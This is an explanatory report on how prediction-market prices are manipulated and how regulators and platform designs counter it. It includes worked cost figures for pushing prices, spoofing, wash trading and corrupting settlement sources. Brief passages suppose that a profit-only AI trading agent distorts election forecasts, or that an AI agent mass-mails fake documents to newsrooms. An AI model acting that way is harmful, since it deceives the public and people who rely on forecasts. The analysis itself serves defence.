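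A trader who has sold "up" contracts might also buy Bitcoin as a hedge. Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that hedging explains the bursts. First, when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so there is little to hedge. Yet a third of those near-certain bets failed after a burst against them. Second, hedgers would tend to buy gradually during the window instead of all at once at the end.

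The researchers used Polymarket's public ledger to estimate who gained. They identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the suspect windows and broke even the rest of the time, while small traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect windows. But the researchers selected these accounts for having profited in those windows. Some may have been lucky, and lucky traders would also break even outside them.

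In the paper's model, this manipulation makes Bitcoin's price less informative. Dealers can't tell whether a late purchase comes from someone with news or someone trying to win a bet, so they move their prices less in response. Hanson and Oprea's manipulator could improve accuracy because the traders who opposed her were paid according to the truth, whereas this contract pays according to a price that the manipulator has moved.

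The researchers propose two remedies, a longer window and settlement on an average price. In a longer window, Bitcoin usually moves further from its starting price, so the same push changes the winner less often. At the close of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, the final imbalance on Binance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price.

Polymarket tried the second remedy a month after the study's first version appeared. From August 14, 2026, it settled the five-minute contract on Bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds. To raise the settlement price by $10, a trader would then have to raise Bitcoin's price by $60 for ten of those seconds or by $10 for the whole minute.

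The signs of manipulation largely disappeared after the switch. Using the same method, the researchers identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in suspect windows during the 79 days before it. In the 79 days after it, those accounts made $8,000. Traders chosen for past profits usually do worse later, so part of that fall might have happened anyway. The end of the bursts on Binance is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on which accounts the researchers chose.

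The incentive to manipulate five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which few people treat as forecasts, can also distort prices that people do read as forecasts. Polymarket's 2024 side market on its own presidential price gave anyone with a large enough side bet a reason to push that price, regardless of what voters believed. A trading agent rewarded only for profit could therefore distort an election forecast if someone listed a contract that paid according to that forecast. Software would also be good at timing these trades. Much of the trading that pushed Bitcoin's price was probably automated already, since the contracts closed every five minutes around the clock.

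### Outcomes that one person controls

George Santos, a former congressman, made money on Kalshi by trading a contract that paid if he attended the State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) summarizes the CFTC's findings. Santos began buying "yes" contracts on February 12. On February 22 he asked his followers on X what kind of suit he should wear to the speech. The price rose within hours, and he sold all his contracts at a profit.

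The next day he wrote that his journey had become a nightmare, and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes after the video, he started buying "no" contracts. On the day of the speech he wrote that he was watching from an airport, and he sold the "no" contracts at a profit too.

The CFTC settled with him on July 31 in its first manipulation case involving a prediction market. He gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid a fine of the same size and accepted a three-year ban from CFTC-registered exchanges. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, he did not admit wrongdoing, and the exchange had found the trades itself and referred them to the agency. Grigera Naón (2026) reported that within hours of the order he vowed to shut Kalshi down.

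The fine was too small to deter similar schemes unless traders expect to be caught. A trader who would gain $17,500 if undetected and lose the same amount if caught comes out ahead on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below half. The ban and the publicity are further deterrents, but they would matter little to someone who trades under another person's name.

Akin Gump suggests that the CFTC did not charge Santos with insider trading because that offence usually requires misusing information that belongs to someone else, and these were his own plans. The agency instead relied on its rule against fraud and manipulation, which requires deception, and his posts met that requirement. The case therefore does not settle whether someone who silently buys at a high price just to create a headline breaks the same rule. In its order, the CFTC also objects more broadly that Santos could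 influence the event and took steps to affect the price, but he settled, so no court has tested that reasoning.

Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z) bans anyone with influence over an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence" and whether or not they deceive anyone. Kalshi used the rule to fine a candidate for governor of California, apparently Kyle Langford, $2,246.36 and suspend him for five years. It gave a candidate in Virginia's Democratic primary for the US Senate a $6,229.30 fine and the same suspension.

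Read literally, the rule would stop every voter from betting on an election, so Kalshi must be choosing when to apply it. Its breadth is still useful against trading agents, because nobody has to prove intent. The company whose agent bought contracts on its own product launch would have broken the rule just by making that purchase, even if the agent had actually forecast an on-time launch. The rule is less useful against an outsider who buys a candidate's contracts to attract donors. Kalshi could argue that a higher price influences the election, but it would first have to show that someone had responded to the price.

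Contracts on what somebody will say in a speech or interview, often called mention markets, are even easier to control. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an executive says "tariff" on a call with investors, and it costs 20 cents. A friend of hers buys 5,000 contracts for $1,000 and collects $5,000 when she says the word. The executive only has to add one word, which she could easily have said anyway. An assistant who drafts her remarks could insert the word and profit the same way without her knowledge.

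These contracts remain widely available despite the CFTC's warnings about outcomes that one person controls. A contract on a single word seldom affects what the public believes about anything important, but other contracts with the same weakness can, such as one on whether a candidate will stay in a race. A struggling candidate could buy "stays in" to raise its price, quote that price to reassure donors, and withdraw a week later.

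### Pressure on the source

A trader who can't influence an event may still be able to influence how it is reported. An employee of the Institute for the Study of War edited a map that settled a Polymarket contract, and people outside The Times of Israel pressured one of its correspondents with death threats. Both men's job was to inform readers, but their work also determined which traders got paid.

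With $14 million depending on the correspondent's blog post, a trader could have offered a bribe of $140,000, only 1% of the money at stake. A source is safe only while corrupting it costs more than traders could win from it. When an exchange lists a contract, it can't know how much traders could win, because the bets come later. A contract that settles on one reporter's account might pass the susceptibility test with $10,000 at stake but fail it badly with $14 million.

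A contract is harder to manipulate if it settles on the middle figure from several independent sources. If three sources put a candidate's vote share at 49.8%, 49.9% and 50.1%, the middle figure is 49.9%. If somebody tampers with the first source so that it reports 60%, the middle figure rises only to 50.1%. That would still reverse the outcome of a contract on whether the candidate gets more than half the vote, so close results remain vulnerable. Sources may also copy one another. Several news organisations repeated Rahil Prakash's fake polls, so a contract that required three media reports of a poll might have accepted one that never took place. An AI agent that can produce convincing documents and send them to many newsrooms would make this weakness easier to exploit.

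Tampering with a source can also mislead people who never look at the contract. Anyone who used the edited map to follow the war in Ukraine got false information.

### True information from an unlawful source

Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army soldier, allegedly moved prices toward the correct outcome. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026), he helped plan the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Prosecutors allege that he used classified information to bet about $33,000 on Polymarket contracts about Venezuela and made nearly $410,000 in profit.

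The CFTC's case against him, made public in April 2026, was its first over insider trading in event contracts. It was also the first to use the "Eddie Murphy Rule", which bars government employees from trading on non-public information they get through their work. Prosecutors also charged him with wire fraud and with unlawfully moving the proceeds.

If the allegations are true, his purchases made the forecasts more accurate. A reader who saw the price of "Maduro out by January 31" rise would have learned something true. Mondaq reports that in March 2026 the CFTC asked the public how to weigh the better prices that informed traders may produce against unfairness and the misuse of information.

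There are good reasons to punish such trades anyway. A sudden price rise could have warned Maduro's guards. Frequent insider trading also makes skilled traders warier of betting against large orders, including a manipulator's.

### The new federal rules

In June 2026, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed new rules on which event contracts the agency could ban. The rules would cover contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or conduct that is illegal under federal or state law. For these contracts, the agency would weigh how useful the price is as information, how easily someone could abuse the market, and whether the exchange can run it properly. *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue* (Marquez, 2026) notes that the proposal was narrower than the list of questions the CFTC had published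 in March. An ordinary election contract seems to involve none of the activities the proposal covers, so Core Principle 3 remains its main protection.

The agency approved the final version on December 4. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that this version takes effect 60 days after official publication. A review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing and can last up to 90 days. The consulting firm KPMG (2026) had pointed out that, under the proposal, contracts could trade before the agency decided to ban them. Under these deadlines, a contract could trade for up to 100 days before a ban if the exchange did not suspend it. A contract on whether a government will fall by the end of the month would have settled long before then.

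The agency thinks event contracts produce useful forecasts and help people hedge against risks. It cites Diercks and colleagues' work on Kalshi as evidence and calls prediction markets "a source of reliable information for news media". It also wants to give exchanges more certainty, and the law firm Katten quotes it as expecting shorter reviews and fewer reversals after a contract has been listed. This would also help traders with money in a contested contract. But people can gain more by falsifying these prices when newspapers and officials rely on them more, so the agency's argument for the markets also supports protecting them better.

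In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, published by the legal website Lawfare, Reed Shaw (2026) argued that the June proposal would turn the agency's failure to review a contract into approval of it. Shaw's main concern was that a later commission with different views would then find it harder to act. Shaw also cited reporting that the agency had cut its workforce, which makes missed reviews more likely.

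The five-minute Bitcoin contract supports part of this criticism. It launched on February 12, and the study that revealed the problem appeared 138 days later, on June 30. The contract raises a question under the susceptibility test, not the new public-interest test, but the timing problem is the same. Evidence of manipulation often comes from trading records, and ten days of trading may be far too little to reveal it.

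In October the CFTC published two more measures, this time about its own authority. It already treats event contracts as swaps, a class of financial contract over which it claims exclusive jurisdiction on registered exchanges, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains. One measure excludes licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap, and the other would expressly include event contracts, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*. The first took effect on publication, and the second is still a proposal. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* says the aim is to prevent states from regulating contracts on sports, politics and culture. If that succeeds, states will be less able to impose stricter rules on manipulation.

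None of these measures limits how much one trader can hold. The most useful step on large positions was November's final rule on data reporting, covered in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). From January 29, 2027, event contracts will follow a reporting system like the one for futures, and exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). On a registered exchange, this should make it easier to see that one person is behind several accounts, as Théo was on Polymarket in 2024, but it would not stop that person from buying.

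Automated traders get little specific attention. The June proposal's table of contents has no heading on them, and its test concerns the contract rather than who trades it. Identity data would help investigators find the person or firm that owns an agent's account, and they could then ask for the agent's instructions and records. The data alone would not show whether a person or a program had chosen a trade.

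The largest gap in the rules is overseas. Core Principle 3 and the new reporting duties apply to exchanges registered with the CFTC, which probably leaves out Polymarket's larger site. KPMG lists blockchain-based markets among the subjects the CFTC may address in later rules. Van Dyke's prosecution suggests that American officials will pursue an American who trades on Polymarket if they can identify him. They would have much more trouble pursuing a foreign government that buys through anonymous accounts, even if its purchases change a price that American newspapers quote.

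## Market designs that make false prices harder to sustain

Any platform, including those outside the CFTC's reach, can make its prices harder to manipulate. A market's manipulation resistance is the cost of keeping its price wrong by a given amount for a given time. That cost is roughly the expected loss on each push multiplied by the number of pushes. In the earlier automated market maker example, keeping the price at 80 cents for a day had an expected cost of $6,000 if other traders reversed every push within an hour, and $250 if nobody did.

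A platform can make each attempt to distort a price more expensive or help other traders reverse the distortion sooner. Most of these measures also burden honest traders, and manipulators can get around many of them.

### Limits on how much one trader can hold

The Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt limited how much each trader could invest. PredictIt let each person put up to $850 into a contract until July 2025, when the limit rose to $3,500, according to Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Says It Can Expand Political Trades With CFTC Deal* (2025). The new limit equals the most an American may give to one candidate's campaign per election, so a supporter can't put more into a PredictIt contract than she could donate to the campaign.

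Kalshi limited every member to $25,000 per contract until February 2023, when it began setting limits contract by contract. In its *Rulebook Amendment Regarding Position Limits* (2023), Kalshi argued that higher limits would attract more trading and still be low enough to deter manipulation. In 2024 it announced that it could take single trades of up to $100 million. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (January 2026) sets a "Position Accountability Level" of $25,000 per member for a contract on control of a legislative chamber. The filing does not define the term, but in futures markets such a level usually lets the exchange question a trader and tell her to stop buying, without forbidding the position.

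Kalshi's 2023 rulebook measured a position by the most the trader could lose on it. A $25,000 limit therefore allowed 62,500 contracts at 40 cents each but 500,000 at 5 cents, so traders could hold the most contracts on unlikely events, such as the fall of a government.

A strict limit on how much each trader can stake works well against a single whale. Suppose 100 traders with $2,000 each put a candidate's chance at 40%, and a whale with $100,000 buys as though victory were certain. Under the formula that Smart and colleagues used, the price rises from 40 cents to 60. If the whale can stake only $3,500, it rises to 41 cents.

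A limit does much less against a crowd. Before the 1999 Berlin state election, the local headquarters of the Free Democratic Party emailed its members about a market whose prices a large newspaper printed every day. *When Predictions Become News* quotes the email, which asked members to buy the party's contracts, then at 4.23%, and pointed out that many citizens took the prices for poll results. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) reports that the effect on the price was temporary.

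Limits also restrain the traders who would correct a false price. Suppose 30 supporters each stake $3,500 on a candidate at 50 cents, buying 210,000 contracts, while the true chance is 40%. To keep the price from rising further, other traders must sell them all those contracts, which means staking $105,000 on the other side. Without a limit, one skilled trader with enough money would do this for an expected profit of $21,000. With a $3,500 limit, it takes 30 skilled traders, each expecting to make $700, and fewer people will study a race for that amount.

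PredictIt also used to limit each contract to 5,000 traders, which could keep people who might correct a price out of the market. The CFTC removed this limit in a July 2025 letter, after PredictIt's lawyers passed on academics' complaints that popular contracts had filled up, become illiquid and stopped trading at market prices.

Small stakes don't necessarily produce bad forecasts. *How We Built a Trustworthy Price*, by Bellwether, a project that tracks Polymarket and Kalshi, cites a 2025 study by Clinton and Huang. In that study, PredictIt, with its $850 limit, forecast the 2024 election better than Polymarket. The two sites also had different traders, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the limit, but it weakens the argument that accurate prices require enormous bets.

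### Paying for a deeper market

A platform or sponsor can pay to make pushes more expensive. The standard tool is an automated market maker designed by Robin Hanson, the logarithmic market scoring rule. As *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) sets out, a trader who moves the probability from p to p′ receives

b × ln(p′/p) if the event happens, and b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't

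A trader with a negative result loses that amount. The sponsor chooses the number b, which sets the market's depth. Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so for a given b the sponsor's total bill depends only on the first and last prices. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor pays the most when traders end up certain and right. That maximum is b × ln(1/0.5) = b × ln 2, or about 69 cents for every dollar of b.

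Suppose b is $10,000 and honest traders have brought the price to 40 cents, the true chance. A manipulator who raises it to 55 cents gains $3,185 if the event happens and loses $2,877 if it doesn't. On average she loses $452. All these sums grow in proportion to b:

| b | Most the sponsor can lose | Cash needed to push the price from 40 to 55 cents | Manipulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
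| $1,000 | $693 | $288 | $45 |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | $2,877 | $452 |
| $100,000 | $69,315 | $28,768 | $4,523 |

Few people would study a local race to collect the $45 that the manipulator loses, but many would for $4,523. A subsidy can therefore make a false price more expensive to create and quicker to disappear, though the trader who corrects it also needs more cash.

Honest traders benefit from the extra depth, so the sponsor bears most of the cost. Setting b at $10,000 in each of the 7,466 congressional markets that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined would expose the sponsor to losses of up to about $52 million. A sponsor would do more good by choosing a few hundred smaller races whose prices reporters are likely to quote, because the largest contracts already attract enough trading and a subsidy can't make people watch the most obscure ones.

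An exchange that uses an order book can instead recruit firms to keep offers available. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program*, which began in March 2024, required participants to quote prices in designated contracts during specified hours. A formula quotes prices all the time, but a manipulator can avoid these required quotes by choosing another contract or waiting until those hours are over.

### Slowing orders down

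Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that stock exchanges instead collect orders for a short interval and fill them together at a single price. These frequent batch auctions would end the race to be a fraction of a second faster than everyone else. Market makers lose money in that race when news breaks and somebody buys at their old prices before they can update them.

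*The Case For Alternative Ordering Mechanisms in Prediction Markets*, by the blogger humaninvariant, suggests starting with ten-second batches of orders for live sports and one-minute batches for news events. Market makers would have less to fear from faster traders, so they are expected to offer more contracts at better prices. That would also make the market more expensive to manipulate.

The single price can also make manipulation more expensive. In the earlier order book, the buyer who raised the price from 40 cents to 55 paid each seller's own price and expected to lose $610. In a batch auction, she would pay 55 cents for every contract and expect to lose $1,200. She can avoid the extra loss by spreading her purchases over four batches, one for each price on offer, but with one-minute batches, other traders then have about three minutes to notice the rising price and sell to her.

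Batch auctions can also stop spoofing if the exchange hides new orders until each auction, because traders can't react to bids they can't see. If the exchange displays unfilled orders between auctions, a spoofer can show a large bid and cancel it before the next auction. Wash trading still works either way, because two accounts with the same owner can set the auction price when hardly anyone else is trading.

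A minimum order lifetime deals with spoofing more directly. If the exchange had required every order to stay in the book for a minute, other traders would have had plenty of time to fill Michael Coscia's large orders. In a very thin market, though, a minute may pass without anyone wanting to trade.

The rule also hurts honest market makers. Suppose one offers to sell 5,000 contracts at 42 cents, and an endorsement raises the candidate's true chance of winning to 52%. If she can't withdraw the offer, faster traders buy everything and she loses $500 on average. To protect herself, she'll offer fewer contracts or ask a higher price. Either change can make it cheaper for a manipulator to push the price up with real purchases, even though the rule makes spoofing more expensive.

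A charge for cancelling orders has a similar drawback. The spoofer who displayed 4,000 false bids in the earlier example gained $6, so a charge of 0.15 cents per cancelled contract would have eliminated her profit. But at that rate, a market maker who replaces a quote for 1,000 contracts 500 times a day would owe $750 a day. An exchange could exempt traders who fill a reasonable share of their orders, but a spoofer could then qualify by letting some of her orders fill. A $6 charge also won't deter someone who wants to create a headline rather than make a trading profit. Neither a charge nor a minimum lifetime affects a trader who buys at too high a price and keeps the contracts.

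Trading halts can hinder a manipulator by giving other traders time to gather money and information. *When Predictions Become News* recommends that platforms consider pausing trading after a sharp, unexplained price move and then reopening with an auction. During the pause, the platform should show the price from before the jump or none at all, because displaying the false price would help the manipulator. A patient manipulator can also avoid triggering a halt. If a move of 10 cents within five minutes triggers one, she can raise the price by 2 cents every ten minutes and reach her 15-cent target in a little more than an hour. Real news will often trigger halts as well, leaving the public without a current price when people most want one.

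### Knowing who owns the accounts

A $3,500 limit per trader does little if one person can open 30 accounts and stake $105,000. Smart and colleagues recommend considering limits on individual trades or total budgets only "where enforceable". A regulated exchange checks its customers' identities, so it can link the 30 accounts to one person, enforce the limit, and spot when she trades with herself.

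Kalshi told the CFTC in 2023 that it could detect violations of its limits even within a single day. Its rulebook at the time counted "undue concentration of positions" as an emergency, so it could apparently step in before anyone had established a trader's intent.

Identity checks don't reveal whose money a customer is using. A manipulator who pays 30 people $100 each to trade for her adds $3,000 to the cost of a $105,000 scheme. The Berlin party members also traded under their own names for a shared purpose. Surveillance staff can look for accounts that buy the same contract within minutes of each other, but honest traders reacting to the same news do that too. *When Predictions Become News* notes that identity checks should already let US platforms track traders' nationalities, but a foreign government could use American stand-ins.

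On Polymarket's overseas site, everyone can see every trade but not who made it. Analysts can still group accounts that received their money from the same place or that trade mainly with one another, the method Sirolly and colleagues used to estimate wash trading. Analysts can then warn readers when one group dominates a market. The exchange can't use these groupings to enforce a position limit, because a manipulator can open new accounts for almost nothing and fund each one separately.

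The Atlantic Council proposes that platforms and regulators require disclosure of large or coordinated positions in markets on elections and national security. Readers could then see, for example, that one holder owned a quarter of the contracts behind a surge. But disclosure makes research less profitable for skilled traders, because others can copy a position before its owner has finished buying. *When Predictions Become News* suggests that platforms publish how concentrated a market is without identifying anyone, which gives readers most of the benefit while hurting those traders less.

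### What to publish beside the price

A manipulator who wants a headline only has to move the number that news organisations show. That number is harder to distort if it is an average over several hours rather than the latest price.

In the market with b at $10,000, raising the price from 40 cents to 55 costs the manipulator an expected $452. If other traders reverse each push after ten minutes and CNN shows the latest price, one push keeps the displayed figure at 55% for ten minutes. If CNN shows a six-hour average instead, the same push raises the figure by less than half a point. Raising the average to 55% takes 36 pushes, with an expected loss of about $16,300, and requires more than $100,000 in cash. Holding the price at 70 cents for three of the six hours also produces an average of 55%, but the expected loss is about $34,600, because the loss on a push grows faster than the push itself.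 Longer averages help at settlement for the same reason.

This multiplication happens only if other traders correct the price. If none do, a single $452 push lasts the whole six hours, and averaging only delays the headline.

Averaging also delays the effect of real news on the published figure. If a debate legitimately moves the price from 40 cents to 60, the six-hour average is only about 43 cents an hour later. News organisations could show both the current price and the average and, when the two differ widely, find out why before reporting either.

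Bellwether publishes an average price across Polymarket and Kalshi, weighting each trade by its number of contracts. If 40,000 contracts trade at 58 cents on one platform and 5,000 at 35 cents on the other, the average is 55.4 cents. A manipulator who attacks a single platform therefore has to outweigh honest trading on both. The average normally covers the last six hours, but Bellwether extends that to 12 and then 24 hours if there have been fewer than ten trades, and it labels the price stale after a day without any. The longer windows help in quiet markets by including more trades, but they also mean that manipulative trading can affect the average for a full day.

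In support of this method, Bellwether cites a proof by the economists Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak that such an average is the best benchmark of its kind when traders want to manipulate it. But weighting by volume encourages wash trading. Suppose someone copied the wash traders in Polymarket's job-growth market and created 93,000 contracts of fake volume at 55 cents, while honest traders exchanged 45,000 contracts at 40 cents. The volume-weighted price would be just over 50 cents. A publisher that weights by volume therefore has to remove suspected wash trades first. A time-weighted average would ignore the fake volume, but it would offer little protection if the order book were so empty that two accounts could set the price by themselves.

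Bellwether also shows how much money it would take to move the price by 5 cents on whichever platform is cheaper to push. Most sites display total volume, and iter.ca's *Judge prediction markets by depth, not volume* proposes replacing it with a similar cost figure. With the cost beside the price, a viewer could distinguish a 55% price that anyone could change for $100 from one that would take $30,000 to change.

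The cost figure doesn't measure accuracy. Across about 3,000 resolved markets, Bellwether found that deeper markets were not systematically more accurate than thin ones. A few well-informed traders can price a small market correctly, but readers can't tell whether they did or somebody manipulated the price.

The cost of moving a price also doesn't include the cost of keeping it there. If two markets each cost $3,000 to move, but traders correct a false price in the first within ten minutes and ignore one in the second, keeping up a false price for an afternoon costs far more in the first. Publishers could also report how quickly similar markets have recovered from past jumps.

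A manipulator could also inflate the published cost of moving the price. After raising a price to 55 cents, she could offer 50,000 contracts at 58 cents, and pushing the price above 58 would then appear to cost $29,000. She'd be happy to sell at that price, so the offer costs her nothing. Large bids just below 55 cents are riskier, because anyone who thinks the contracts are worth 40 cents will sell to her. A publisher should therefore calculate the cost of moving the price in each direction and show the lower one.

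*When Predictions Become News* goes further and recommends a liquidity floor, below which broadcasters would not report a price at all. (Its author discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi.) A floor doesn't harm honest traders and removes much of the reward for pushing prices in thin markets, though people could still share screenshots on social media. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* questions whether news organisations would follow such a rule when ignoring it would give them a fresh update on a race. CNN's payments from Kalshi strengthen that doubt, so it might work better for the platforms to build the floor into the data they supply.

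### Markets built to guide decisions

Some organisations set up markets to help them make decisions. In 2005 and 2006, GE Energy let employees trade securities on new technology ideas, then funded research into the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days of trading. An employee who wanted funding for her own idea therefore had a reason to overpay for its securities.

Chen and colleagues, who describe the GE market, studied when such a market can still produce an honest forecast. In their model, two traders each trade once with a market maker that uses the logarithmic rule. Alice trades first and also gains from a high final price, as a vaccine maker would if health officials ordered doses based on a market's flu forecast. Bob trades second. He has his own information and no outside incentive, and he knows about Alice's incentive.

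In one example, with the amounts scaled up to a b of $1,000, Alice receives $10 from outside the market for every percentage point in the final price. Good news would make her own estimate 64%, and bad news would make it 54%. If Bob believes she has good news, he'll set the final price 10 points higher than he otherwise would. If her news is bad, moving the price to 64% anyway loses her an expected $21 in the market but earns her an extra $100 from outside if Bob believes her. Bob knows this, so he can't assume that a price of 64% means her news is good.

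Alice can convince Bob by overshooting. If she has good news, she moves the price to about 75%, which costs her an expected $28. With bad news, the same trade would cost her $100, as much as she could gain by deceiving him. Bob can therefore infer that her news is good and use his own information to correct the price. The final price then reflects everything the two of them know, although anyone who looked before Bob traded saw a price that was too high. Chen and colleagues compare this with Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers get degrees because less able workers would lose more than they gained by imitating them.

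Even when the honest outcome is possible, it is not guaranteed, because the model always has other stable outcomes in which Alice sometimes makes the same trade whatever her news, and Bob learns less. In some cases no overshoot can convince Bob that Alice's news is good, because she would pay more to make him believe it when her news is bad than when it is good.

The damage is greater if Bob knows only that Alice might have an outside incentive. If she has none and her news is good, she moves the price to 64%. If she has one and her news is bad, she can make the same trade for $21, and Bob can't tell the two cases apart. Chen and colleagues proved that some information is then lost whenever the outside incentive is large enough, even if she is unlikely to have one.

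Anonymous prediction markets are usually in this position. That strengthens the case for making campaigns and their senior staff declare their trades, which *When Predictions Become News* suggests as an alternative to banning those trades. Hanson and Oprea were more optimistic about unknown manipulators because the other traders in their model can gather more information when there is more to gain from it, while Bob's information is fixed.

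A market can also reward lying when nobody has an outside incentive. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire one of two developers and runs a market on each one's chance of finishing a project on time. She cancels all trades about the one she doesn't hire. The market price implies a 60% chance for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert trades honestly, the manager hires B and cancels the trades on A, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer. The expert gets paid for improving the forecast for A from 60% to 70%, and the lie about B costs her nothing because those trades are void.

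To remove this incentive, the manager has to give each developer some chance of being hired and pay more for forecasts about the less likely one. Suppose she hires the favourite with 95% probability and the other with 5%, and divides each payment by the probability of that hire. Trades on the less likely developer then count one time in 20 but pay 20 times as much. With b at $1,000, correcting A's price from 60% to 70% earns the expert about $22 on average, whoever the favourite is. Pushing B's price from 80% to 69% now costs the expert about $31 on average, so she no longer profits from lying.

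Chen and colleagues proved that every market that strictly rewards honest forecasts needs this element of chance. If the manager would never hire A, she could never check a forecast about A, so the market couldn't reward the expert for getting it right.

With a 5% chance of hiring A, the project's chance of finishing on time falls from 80% to 79.5%. The manager could make that drop smaller by lowering the 5%, but the payments would then grow. If A's market opens at 50%, the manager's largest possible payment for forecasts about A is about $13,900 at a 5% chance of hiring A and $693,000 at a 0.1% chance. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) raises the same objection and looks for a way to avoid random decisions.

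Traders also have to believe that the manager will obey the lottery. Chen and colleagues doubt that she would knowingly hire the slower developer, and a central bank seems even less likely to choose an interest rate by lottery. If traders expect her to ignore an inconvenient draw, they have the same reason to lie as before.

The lottery works only if experts don't care who gets the job. Boutilier (2012) analysed payments that compensate an expert who does care. For example, if she would gain $5,000 from A being hired, the manager could pay her an extra $5,000 when B gets the job. To do that, the manager has to know about the $5,000. Boutilier found that the expert's incentive to misreport depends on how uncertain the manager is about her interests. On an anonymous exchange, nobody else knows what a trader stands to gain.

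## What changes when AI agents trade in large numbers

False prices last longest where nobody checks them. Software can check thousands of contracts for very little money, so a market with many AI agents might correct a false price almost at once. But those agents might also copy a manipulator's trades, or all trade on the same fake poll.

### How much of the trading is automated

*How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, analyzes all 1.65 billion trades on Polymarket between September 2025 and August 2026. It counts a wallet (a blockchain account) as machine-run if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders that month. Only 12,685 of 2.35 million wallets passed this test, but they made 63% of the trades and moved 28% of the money. In August, trades with a machine on at least one side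 accounted for almost half the money traded.

The test is strict, so it misses any program that pauses overnight. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that a Bloomberg analysis counted 5% of wallets as bots and attributed 75% of the volume to them. The two counts cover different periods and probably define a bot differently. By either count, a small number of programs trade far more than the typical person, who made 46 trades in six weeks, according to the Pew Research Center.

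The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) looked at a narrower group, the 12,355 Polymarket wallets that had placed longshot bets. It defined a longshot bet as at least $2,500 staked within an hour on an outcome priced at 35 cents or less. The report classed 760 of these wallets as bots, meaning they "appear to be at least partly automated".

Many of these programs trade without forecasting the events they bet on. If "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 49, a bot can buy one of each for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. DL News reported on a study that found traders, many of them apparently using bots, had made almost $40 million in a year from mispriced Polymarket bets of this general kind. Other bots quote prices, copy successful accounts, or react to changes in Bitcoin's price within a second.

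Automation doesn't guarantee a profit. Bitquery found that machine-run wallets together lost about $473,000 before fees and $2.8 million after fees in markets that opened and settled between August 11 and 19, 2026. About 34% of these wallets made a profit, compared with 38% of other wallets.

An agent run by a language model can instead estimate a candidate's chances and plan a series of trades. Ordinary investors can now use such agents. The trading platform Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in September the investing app Public introduced agents that trade Kalshi's event contracts or use the prices as a signal for a customer's other investments. Nobody knows how much money is controlled by agents that plan their trades,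 because the ledger shows only when a wallet traded. Bitquery's test would classify a language model that trades twice a day as a person.

*Prediction Arena* (2026) gave several language models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket between February 9 and March 9, 2026. They lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket, where they had to find their own markets. A month of trading involves a lot of luck, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. Still, such a large difference between platforms suggests that how an agent finds and places its bets can matter as much as which model it uses.

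### Experiments with language-model traders

An agent can correct a false price only if it works out what other traders know. For example, suppose a contract pays $1 only if three traders' private clues are all good. A trader with a bad clue should sell at any price above zero. A trader with a good clue who sees the price fall should infer that someone else probably has a bad one, and stop buying.

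*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can reason this way. In each market, three agents received private clues that together revealed whether a contract would pay $1 or nothing. They traded with an automated market maker that used Hanson's logarithmic rule. Galanis varied the difficulty of the puzzle, the starting price, the number of rounds, the instructions and whether the agents could post public comments. He ran 1,772 markets with eight models, then repeated the experiment after telling the agents what had worked the first time.

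The median market probability of the correct answer was almost 100% in the two easier puzzles, 73% in the hard one, and 50% in the hardest, no better than a coin flip. The hardest is a version of the well-known dirty faces puzzle, in which each person can see everyone's face except her own. She has to work out whether hers is dirty from what the others do, knowing that they are reasoning about her in the same way. People usually manage about two steps of such reasoning, and the agents reached a similar limit.

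Whether the price started at 30, 50 or 70 cents made no detectable difference on average, but it did matter in the hardest puzzle. This suggests that a manipulator's false price is most likely to influence agents when they can't work out the answer themselves.

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. They did better on the three easier puzzles but not on the hardest, where prices went from confidently wrong to near 50 cents. Those prices were less useful than correct ones would have been, but much less misleading than the earlier ones.

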